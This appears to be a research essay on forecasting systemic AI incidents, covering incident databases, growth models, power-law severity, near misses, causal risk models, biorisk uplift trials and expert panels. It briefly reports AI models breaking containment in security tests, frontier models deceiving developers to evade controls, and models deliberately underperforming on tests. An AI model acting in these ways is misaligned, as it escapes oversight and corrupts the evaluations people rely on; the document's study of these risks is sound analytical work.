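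Samotsvety wanted to estimate the chance that a solar storm would kill more than a million people in one year. They put the chance that a Carrington-sized storm would do so between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. That thousandfold range is much larger than the disagreement about how often such storms occur. Forecasters of systemic AI incidents are also uncertain about both the frequency and the severity of the incidents, and the frequency may be changing as well.

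### What incident databases count

Smaller events provide more data. The AI Incident Database holds well over a thousand of them, but its entries vary in how much harm they involve. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors decide whether AI is implicated using a but-for test similar to the one in the draft EU guidance. They count several news reports about one event as one incident, and record a danger that has not yet led to any event separately as an "issue". They record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

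Each incident adds one to the total, whatever its size. In one, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. In another, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In a third, Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many deployments of one model, should count as one incident or many. This matters a great deal for systemic incidents, because harm that spreads could be recorded as a single entry.

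*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of database entries can differ from the number of harms. It estimates how many conversations a year involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who had sought support. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations covered by those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries covered one person each, while three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

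A raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how readily people report it. If incidents double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model intended to separate these effects. It divides incidents by estimates of exposure, corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to allow for changes in public attention. For a five-year forecast, growth in use and growth in harm per use both matter because either one raises the number of serious incidents, while growth in reporting raises only the number recorded.

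The counts keep rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 incidents for 2025, 55% more than the 233 for 2024. More recent figures go by the date editors added an entry, which may be years after the event. Atherton counted 108 new entries in the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026. The database added 109 in the next three months, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 for May to July. The database's incident numbers have since passed 1,780, according to its *Chatbot developers* page.

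Some of this growth comes from the editors' own research. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because election deepfakes there led Atherton to search local news and work backwards through earlier cases. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Atherton and McGregor also caution against using counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

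A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, which did not depend on news coverage, found a different pattern. The share reporting any AI incident at their own organisation was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, according to Stanford HAI. These answers suggest that AI incidents are becoming more frequent in the organisations that have them, but not more widespread. The survey did not cover China, and executives may not hear about every failure.

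The OECD's automated monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026. Of 17 entries dated 1 and 2 December, the OECD classed nine as hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could destroy humanity and a Danish central bank statement about cyber risk. Only one of the nine described attacks that defenders had stopped, in that case AI-driven attacks on Greek ministries. A forecaster who treated the hazards as near misses would mostly be counting warnings.

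### A forecast of the incident count

In January 2026 a team from a forecasting hackathon published a model of how many incidents the AI Incident Database would record each year. It mainly uses Poisson regression, a standard way of modelling counts, in which the expected number of incidents is multiplied by the same factor every year. The team let that factor change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb, and gave recent years extra weight. A second model divided the total among types of risk. To get a range, the team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions.

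They then tested the model on the years 2022 to 2024, fitting it only to earlier data and comparing its predictions with what the database later recorded. They also compared it with a rule that assumed the recent average would continue. The model did much better than this rule in 2024, when incidents surged, but did not beat it every year. They used the errors from these tests to set the width of the range for future years.

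The forecast is that the yearly count will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, with the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of AI system safety. That means growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. The 55% increase from 2024 to 2025 falls within that range. At those rates, the 362 incidents in 2025 would rise to about 520 to 585 in 2026. Editors added 365 entries in the nine months to July, or nearly 490 a year. This is slightly below the forecast, but many of those entries describe older events, so the comparison isn't a proper test.

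The team predicted the number of recorded incidents, which depends on journalists and editors as well as on AI. They report that one person compiled half of the reports in the database, so a change in that person's habits could look like a trend in AI safety. The model also assumes that growth continues without levelling off, and it leaves out the effects of new regulation. The three test years included a single surge, so they provide little evidence of how well the model would predict a slowdown.

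Poisson regression also treats incidents as independent, although they come in clusters. A new voice-cloning tool leads to dozens of similar frauds, and a faulty model makes the same mistake for every customer. Ignoring this clustering tends to make the estimated range too narrow. The assumption fits systemic incidents especially poorly, because they happen when failures are connected, as in a common-cause failure.

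The forecast's growth rate could still inform an estimate of systemic risk. If the 2% yearly rate from the outage example grows by 43% to 62% a year, the five-year probability is 21% to 28%, compared with 9.5% at a constant rate. Using this growth rate is reasonable only if recorded incidents are rising because people use AI more or because it does more harm per use. The rate is too high if much of the rise comes from better reporting, or if the new incidents are mostly deepfakes, which can multiply without making a payment system more fragile.

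### From frequency to severity

The forecast doesn't cover how serious the incidents will be. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to rate the severity of the database's entries from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm). To test these ratings, a pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rate ten incidents, each for ten types of harm. The reviewers' agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. The study describes this as only "fair". Several language models matched the reviewers' later consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The automated ratings are therefore about as good as the human ones, but neither is a firm basis for estimating how often severe incidents occur.

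Money is easier to put on a scale, at least where someone has added up the losses. Forecasters who have some data on moderate losses can extend them to larger ones with a power law, a pattern in which multiplying the size of an event by a fixed amount always divides its frequency by a fixed amount. If N(x) is the yearly number of events that cost at least x, then

N(x) = N(x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−α).

Here x₀ is a size whose frequency is known, and the exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Raising the minimum size from $1 billion to $100 billion divides the rate by 100^α. As an invented example, suppose that AI incidents costing at least $1 billion occurred at a rate of 10% a year.

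| Exponent | Rate divided by | Yearly rate at $100 billion | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The same record of $1 billion losses therefore leads to estimates that differ fortyfold depending on the exponent, which a small data set cannot determine precisely. With ten losses above $1 billion and a best estimate of 1 for the exponent, the standard error is about 0.3. Lowering or raising the exponent by one standard error would change the divisor from 100 to about 23 or 430.

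Large volcanic eruptions are an example of an exponent near 1. According to Samotsvety, eruptions of size 6 on the volcanic explosivity index happen every 50 to 100 years, and those of size 7 every 500 to 1,000 years. Each step on the index means roughly ten times as much erupted material, so eruptions ten times larger are about ten times rarer.

The exponent also determines how much of the expected damage comes from incidents of each size. With an exponent of 1, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute as much to the long-run average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, because they are ten times larger and ten times rarer. With an exponent of 0.7, each higher band contributes about twice as much as the one below it, and the average depends mostly on disasters that may not have happened yet. With an exponent of 1.5, each higher band contributes about a third as much.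 Two forecasters who agree on the chance of a $1 billion incident but assume different exponents could therefore disagree widely about how much to spend on preventing the worst incidents.

A power law also assumes that large events are bigger versions of small ones. This is plausible for an outage that lasts longer or reaches more customers. It is less plausible where a larger loss needs a different cause, such as several critical sectors failing at once because they all depend on one model. Losses from chatbot errors and deepfake scams may contain no information about such a failure. Losses may also have a ceiling if backup systems or government intervention stop them from growing. Extrapolating too far can go badly wrong. When Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from deaths in AI incidents to the death of all of humanity, none of the fitted curves passed its test. Going from $1 billion to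 $100 billion is a much shorter step, but it still requires some losses near $1 billion, and AI has produced few that anyone would call systemic.

### Near misses

Near misses can help estimate the rate of serious incidents before any have occurred. A near miss is an event that progressed toward a serious incident but stopped before causing serious harm. If f dangerous events happen each year, and each has a probability q of leading to a serious incident, the hazard rate is roughly f × q. Ten dangerous events a year with a 1% chance each would give a rate of 10% a year. US nuclear regulators have long used a similar method, estimating the chance that a significant reactor fault would have gone on to damage the core.

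The method requires a consistent rule about which events to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses broadly, as events that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor use a stricter definition, in which an outside factor must have prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't qualify. The database would include a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

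Legal definitions also differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has happened. California's SB 53 also requires companies to report some events that precede harm. For example, they must report when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

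Events in 2026 show how hard near misses are to interpret. During the summer, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. These were actual intrusions for the organisations affected, and they were near misses only in relation to a systemic incident, because the harm did not spread widely.

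In October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models. News of the flaws leaked early, and some large organisations restricted access to their sites as a precaution. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. AI's known role was defensive, so a forecaster could reasonably leave the case out of a count of AI near misses. It still belongs in an estimate of how easily an AI-assisted attack could spread through shared software.

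One reading of these events is that the risk is rising. Models at more than one company got past the boundaries of their tests, which suggests a shared weakness rather than one engineer's carelessness. The PHP flaws show that AI can help people find serious faults in software that most of the web depends on, and attackers can use similar models. If this reading is right, f has gone up, and the next case may involve a worse flaw or someone less cautious finding it.

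The other reading is that the defences worked. The intrusions stayed limited, and the companies disclosed them. Researchers reported the PHP flaws, maintainers fixed them, and website operators had time to protect themselves. Each of these responses is a reason to think q is low, and what people learned from them may lower it further.

Both readings can be true, because f and q can move in opposite directions. Five dangerous events a year, each with a 2% chance of becoming a serious incident, give the same hazard rate as 20 events with a 0.5% chance each. A rise in near misses alone therefore does not show that a serious incident has become more likely. The recorded rise may also exaggerate the rise in f, since one company's disclosure gives others a reason to search their own records for similar cases.

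The evidence that q is low is weaker. Suppose there have been five dangerous events and none became systemic. If each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, there was still a 59% chance that none would. The reason the harm stopped also matters. A patch that arrives in time is evidence of a working defence. But if a model entered a company's system and did little damage only because its task required nothing more, no defence held, and a different task might have led to more damage. The cases of 2026 justify raising the estimated frequency of dangerous events somewhat, but they give little reason to assume that nearly all of those events will stop before becoming systemic.

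A better estimate of q would require counting every dangerous event, including those a safeguard stopped as designed. The AI Incident Database mostly leaves out the events that safeguards stopped. Aviation and other mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

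## Causal models: breaking an incident into steps and estimating each

The weakest number in the outage example was the guess that AI will cause one in ten shared failures. A forecaster can instead list the conditions needed for an AI failure to spread and estimate the probability of each separately. Forecasters call this decomposition, and the resulting diagram or formula is a causal model.

Take again the banks that approve payments with the same AI model. For a faulty update to stop payments, the supplier must release one this year (say 30%), tests must miss the fault (20%), the update must reach most of the banks before anyone notices (50%), and the banks must have no other way of approving payments in time (20%). Multiplying the four gives 0.6%. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 50%, for example, applies to faults subtle enough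 to pass the tests, so it should be higher than the figure for faults in general.

Payments could also stop by another route, such as an attack on the company that hosts the model. If the chance of that is 0.4% and the two routes are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − (0.994 × 0.996), or almost exactly 1%. For rare events, adding the probabilities (here 0.6% + 0.4%) is accurate enough. If only one of two branches can happen, the forecaster multiplies the probability of the incident in each branch by the probability of that branch, then adds the two products.

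### A million deaths within ten years

In 2024 Samotsvety also asked its forecasters for the chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. One forecaster gave the reasoning as three numbers: a 40% chance of superintelligence within the decade, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Together they give

(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.

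This 40% was the highest of six answers, and the lowest was 1%. The forecaster counted wars fought with AI as well as AI misuse and AI takeover, which helps explain why the figure without superintelligence is as high as 20%.

The table changes one input at a time, over ranges chosen for illustration.

| Input | Forecaster's figure | Range tried | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence | 40% | 5% to 80% | 22.5% to 60% |
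| Chance of a million deaths with it | 70% | 5% to 95% | 14% to 50% |
| Chance of a million deaths without it | 20% | 1% to 40% | 29% to 52% |

Which input matters most depends on how uncertain each one is. Over these ranges, the first two inputs matter about equally. For small changes, the third matters most. Raising it by ten percentage points adds six points to the answer, compared with five for the first and four for the second. Halving each input in turn gives another ranking, in which the input estimated at 70% has the largest effect.

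A sceptic who gives superintelligence only a 5% chance but accepts the other two numbers still gets 22.5%. To get to about 1%, the sceptic must also reject the 20% estimate for AI that is not superintelligent. Using the lowest value for each of the three inputs gives 1.2%. Much of the gap between 1% and 40% could therefore come from disagreement about that 20% estimate, which a debate about when superintelligence will arrive would not address.

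The forecaster added that a million deaths without superintelligence would be more likely if developers came close to building it. A more detailed tree would give that case its own branch. A five-year version would also need new inputs, because halving the old ones ignores timing. If superintelligence arrived in the fourth year, it would have only a year or so to do harm.

### From a test score to an estimate of losses

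*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed, six-step procedure, mainly for deliberate misuse of AI. For each scenario, the procedure multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt would cause.

The first step is to choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, there were 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, so the researchers kept a small set of plausible ones. Most had precedents, and together they covered the main ways AI might help attackers.

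Second, they break each scenario into parameters: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage it does. They divide the chance of success into smaller steps until an expert could reasonably estimate each one. Finer steps show where AI helps most. But experts may each imagine a different way of completing a narrow step, and their combined estimates may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

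The third step is to estimate every parameter for a world without AI, using historical rates and case studies. An expert then reviews the numbers. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three.

Fourth, they choose an indicator of what AI can do, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and rank its tasks by difficulty. Fifth, experts estimate each parameter, assuming that a given task is the hardest one an attacker's AI can do. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and may revise them.

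The last step is a simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from one expert's range, calculates the yearly losses, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The resulting spread of possible losses can support a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

When estimates are multiplied, modest changes compound quickly. If AI raised the number of attackers by 20%, attempts per attacker by 50%, the success rate by half and the damage per successful attack by 20%, expected losses would more than triple (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.24). Errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

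*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. With ten parameters and five levels of AI ability for each benchmark, this scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

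In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and the phishing scenario had the largest proportional increase. Estimated losses were much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. No single parameter explained the increase across scenarios. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more effective or more damaging.

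In the other two scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* losses. One reason was that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The other was the way they gave their estimates. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average.

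In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, so the two groups' estimates of the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the simulated experts' results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well.

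Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The results are expected yearly losses for each scenario, so they can't be read as probabilities of a systemic incident. A thousand separate attacks on small firms could have the same expected loss as a small chance of one attack that closes every hospital in a region. The method's creators also don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time.

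### The nuclear precedent

The techniques behind such models come largely from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale use as the Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975. The study combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as a damaged core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

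Nuclear analysts can fill in these diagrams with fairly reliable numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes nuclear models with thousands of scenarios, whose probabilities come from operating records, component tests and expert judgement. Nuclear analysts also carry out a separate safety analysis of a limited set of accidents without assigning probabilities to them.

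Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing a thousand valves, but they can't estimate the chance that a language model misunderstands an unusual instruction in the same way, because nobody can list the unusual instructions in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates, and that its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. The paper keeps the causal pathways of the nuclear method but replaces exact probabilities with broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten.

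Bands also suit the payments example better. If each of its four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could lie anywhere from 0.04% to nearly 10%. Reaching those extremes would require all four errors to be in the same direction, but even a much narrower range makes "0.6%" look too precise. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants also worried that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Murray co-wrote that paper too, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these models.

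### Human-caused epidemics

A forecaster can also leave most of the chain to expert judgement and examine how one condition changes the answer. This requires a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event if something else happens first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under a series of assumptions about what AI could do. The table shows the experts' median answers, with five-year figures calculated as if every year carried the same risk as 2028.

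| Assumption | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from getting around AI models' restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA and similar material screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates of how AI capabilities would change the risk.

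These figures cover large epidemics from any human cause, so only the increase above 0.3% measures the effect of AI. Such epidemics also are not systemic incidents in the sense used here.

The first two rows put the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall, which implies that the experts gave the capability at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. This is only a rough check, since a group's medians don't have to fit together as one person's beliefs should. Most participants did expect that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

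Taken literally, the experts' own answers now imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median in a later survey of 77 forecasters was still 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly. The participants were different, and some may not have known about the test result. When an AI passes a test early, people may also conclude that the test was a poorer guide to real danger than they had thought. A conditional forecast made beforehand may not allow for that.

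The later survey accompanied a trial that measured one step directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

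With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but a modest one remains plausible. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. It also did not test people who already had laboratory skills.

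The result is very different for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert comparison. A causal model that used these scores for the laboratory step would have greatly overstated how much AI helped there. The cyber models have the same problem, because they also have to translate test scores into real-world success.

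Forecasters had expected the laboratory trial to show a larger effect, with a median prediction that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning the result, they lowered their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is reasonable if laboratory work by novices is only one of several routes to an outbreak.

Their answers about future trials allow a rough estimate of how much of the risk depends on that route. If a new trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in one step would then multiply the total by about 2.3, which implies that about a third of the risk depends on that step, assuming the rest does not change. If the success rate with AI were 50%, the median would be 1.3%, which implies a share of 37%. With shares of this size, the 1.4-fold effect in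 Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate would raise the total risk by only about 13% to 15%.

### When many failures share one cause

For systemic harm, the most important question is usually whether the failures are connected. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious system failure in a given year, so that on average one fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million, and the chance that all 100 do is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

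Now suppose that a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from an AI model that all of them use, and that a serious fault in it disables every hospital at once. Each hospital still has a 1% chance of failure a year, and the average is still one failure a year. But all 100 now have a 0.1% chance of failing together each year, or about 0.5% over five years. A forecaster who assumed that hospitals fail independently would estimate each hospital's risk correctly but miss almost all of the risk of a systemic incident.

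Past data would probably not reveal the mistake, because even a complete ten-year record from all 100 hospitals would have a 99% chance of containing no shared failure. The forecaster has to find the connection by examining what the hospitals depend on. The causal model should then include failure of the shared AI model once, as a common cause of all the hospital failures, with its own probability.

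Backup systems can have the same weakness. If a main system and its backup each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each system's failures come from a model they share, both fail about one time in 900. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several AI agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement can look like confirmation.

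The hospitals could reduce the risk of all failing at once by using several suppliers. If ten suppliers each served ten of the hospitals, and their models failed independently, a simultaneous failure of all 100 would again be practically impossible. The chance that some group of ten fails together would be about 1% a year, so failures would be more frequent but would usually affect ten hospitals instead of 100.

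That remedy depends on the suppliers' models making different errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports on experiments with AI agents in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies tended to make the same errors more often than two weaker models from the same company. If this also holds outside the simulation, buying from several suppliers will protect less than the calculation suggests, and the protection may shrink as models improve. The effect could be weaker or stronger in real markets, and the experiments did not cover hospitals or payment systems. Still, they give forecasters a reason not to treat a second supplier as fully independent.

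### Errors that causal models tend to make

A causal model includes only the routes to an incident that its builders thought of. Engineers can add a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens in a way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged leaving out some routes. They also chose scenarios based partly on historical evidence, so their models are less likely to include something new, such as an AI agent carrying out an attack by itself. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Underestimating the risk is less of a problem when comparing defences than when claiming that a risk is acceptably small.

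Catastrophes missing from a list can make up a large part of the risk. Samotsvety's forecasters included a category for catastrophes not on their list and gave it a 21% chance of killing more than a million people in at least one year of the decade. Only war and natural pandemics received higher estimates. One forecaster remarked that this was odd, given how hard they had tried to list everything.

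A second error is to treat the steps as independent when they aren't. If four checks on an AI system's output each miss 10% of faults, and the checks are independent, one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one AI model performs all the checks, and 2% of faults are of a kind it can't recognise, at least one fault in 50 gets through. The number of possible links also grows quickly with the number of parameters, from ten pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

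The cyber models deal with part of this problem, because experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the AI has a stated level of ability. However, the models leave out other links, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 attempts and a 1% success rate, and the other with 300 attempts and a 3% success rate. The average number of successes is five, but multiplying average attempts by the average success rate gives four.

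The tests can also be a shared source of error. If they underestimate what AI can do, perhaps because a model deliberately performs badly when tested, the estimate for every scenario that relies on them will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would matter more than any other parameter in a causal model that included it explicitly.

Long chains produce a third error. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give 35%, while ten steps with a 70% chance give less than 3%, so slightly underestimating each step makes the event look very unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump's win can't prove that 2% was wrong, but keeping the chance at 50% for every stage is a weakness that other estimates can easily repeat. A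 candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should go up. Likewise, once a fault has got past three safeguards, the estimated chance that it gets past a fourth should go up.

Some errors make the estimate too high. Most models assume fixed defences, although defenders respond to attacks, and a forecaster who keeps adding routes can inflate the total as easily as a long chain can shrink it. Forecasters can check a result by seeing whether a second model with a different structure agrees, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, or by comparing it with a base rate. The 0.6% for a bad update that stops payments is compatible with the earlier 2% a year for all AI-caused shared failures, if other sectors and routes account for the rest. But if a model meant to cover every sector gave only 0.05%, a missing route or an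 overlong chain would be a more likely explanation than a fortyfold improvement on the record of past outages, even allowing for the guess behind the 2%.

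## Expert panels: how judgements are collected and combined

Base rates and causal models both depend on judgement, such as the guess that AI will cause one in ten shared failures. Expert panels collect such judgements from many people under fixed rules. Without rules, experts asked about an "AI disaster" may picture different events, and those who speak later may adjust their answers towards earlier ones.

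### Structured elicitation

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the chance that an AI failure will stop payments at ten or more banks by 2030. The regulator first defines what counts, including how long payments must stop and who will decide whether AI was the cause. Each expert then gives an estimate and reasons privately, so that a famous professor's figure doesn't become everyone's starting point. The regulator circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and anyone may revise. An expert who said 1% may discover that colleagues who said 15% had included attacks on payment networks, which the definition covers but the expert had overlooked. Another expert may read the same reasons and keep an estimate of 1%.

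This cycle of anonymous answers, feedback and revision is called the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, covering subjects from health care to manufacturing.

Letting experts revise their answers removes disagreements that come from misreading the question. It can also lead them to move towards the middle just because they see that their answer is unusual. Once the experts have read one another's comments, their answers are no longer independent, so close agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

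The format in which people enter a probability can affect their estimates more than any of the factors above. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique from November 2025, cites an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A researcher who worked on the panel's report replied that this was a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not with question wording in general. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about any panel's smallest figures.

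Organisers can also pay for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who believes 20% can expect a score of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.18 for reporting 5% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. But nobody can calculate the score until the outcome is known, so the rule does little to encourage careful answers about 2050.

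### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how a team from MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to compare AI risks, drawing on the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

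The 24 risks ranged from loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks in fields where they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The full scale from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three.

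| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant local disruption |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Critical services fail in a region |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional or national collapse |
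| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Continental or global collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe one. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic", the top level, was therefore giving a 20% chance that the risk would cause at least one kind of harm at that level, whether deaths, financial losses or something less tangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

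The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue as they are, without adding AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

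| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
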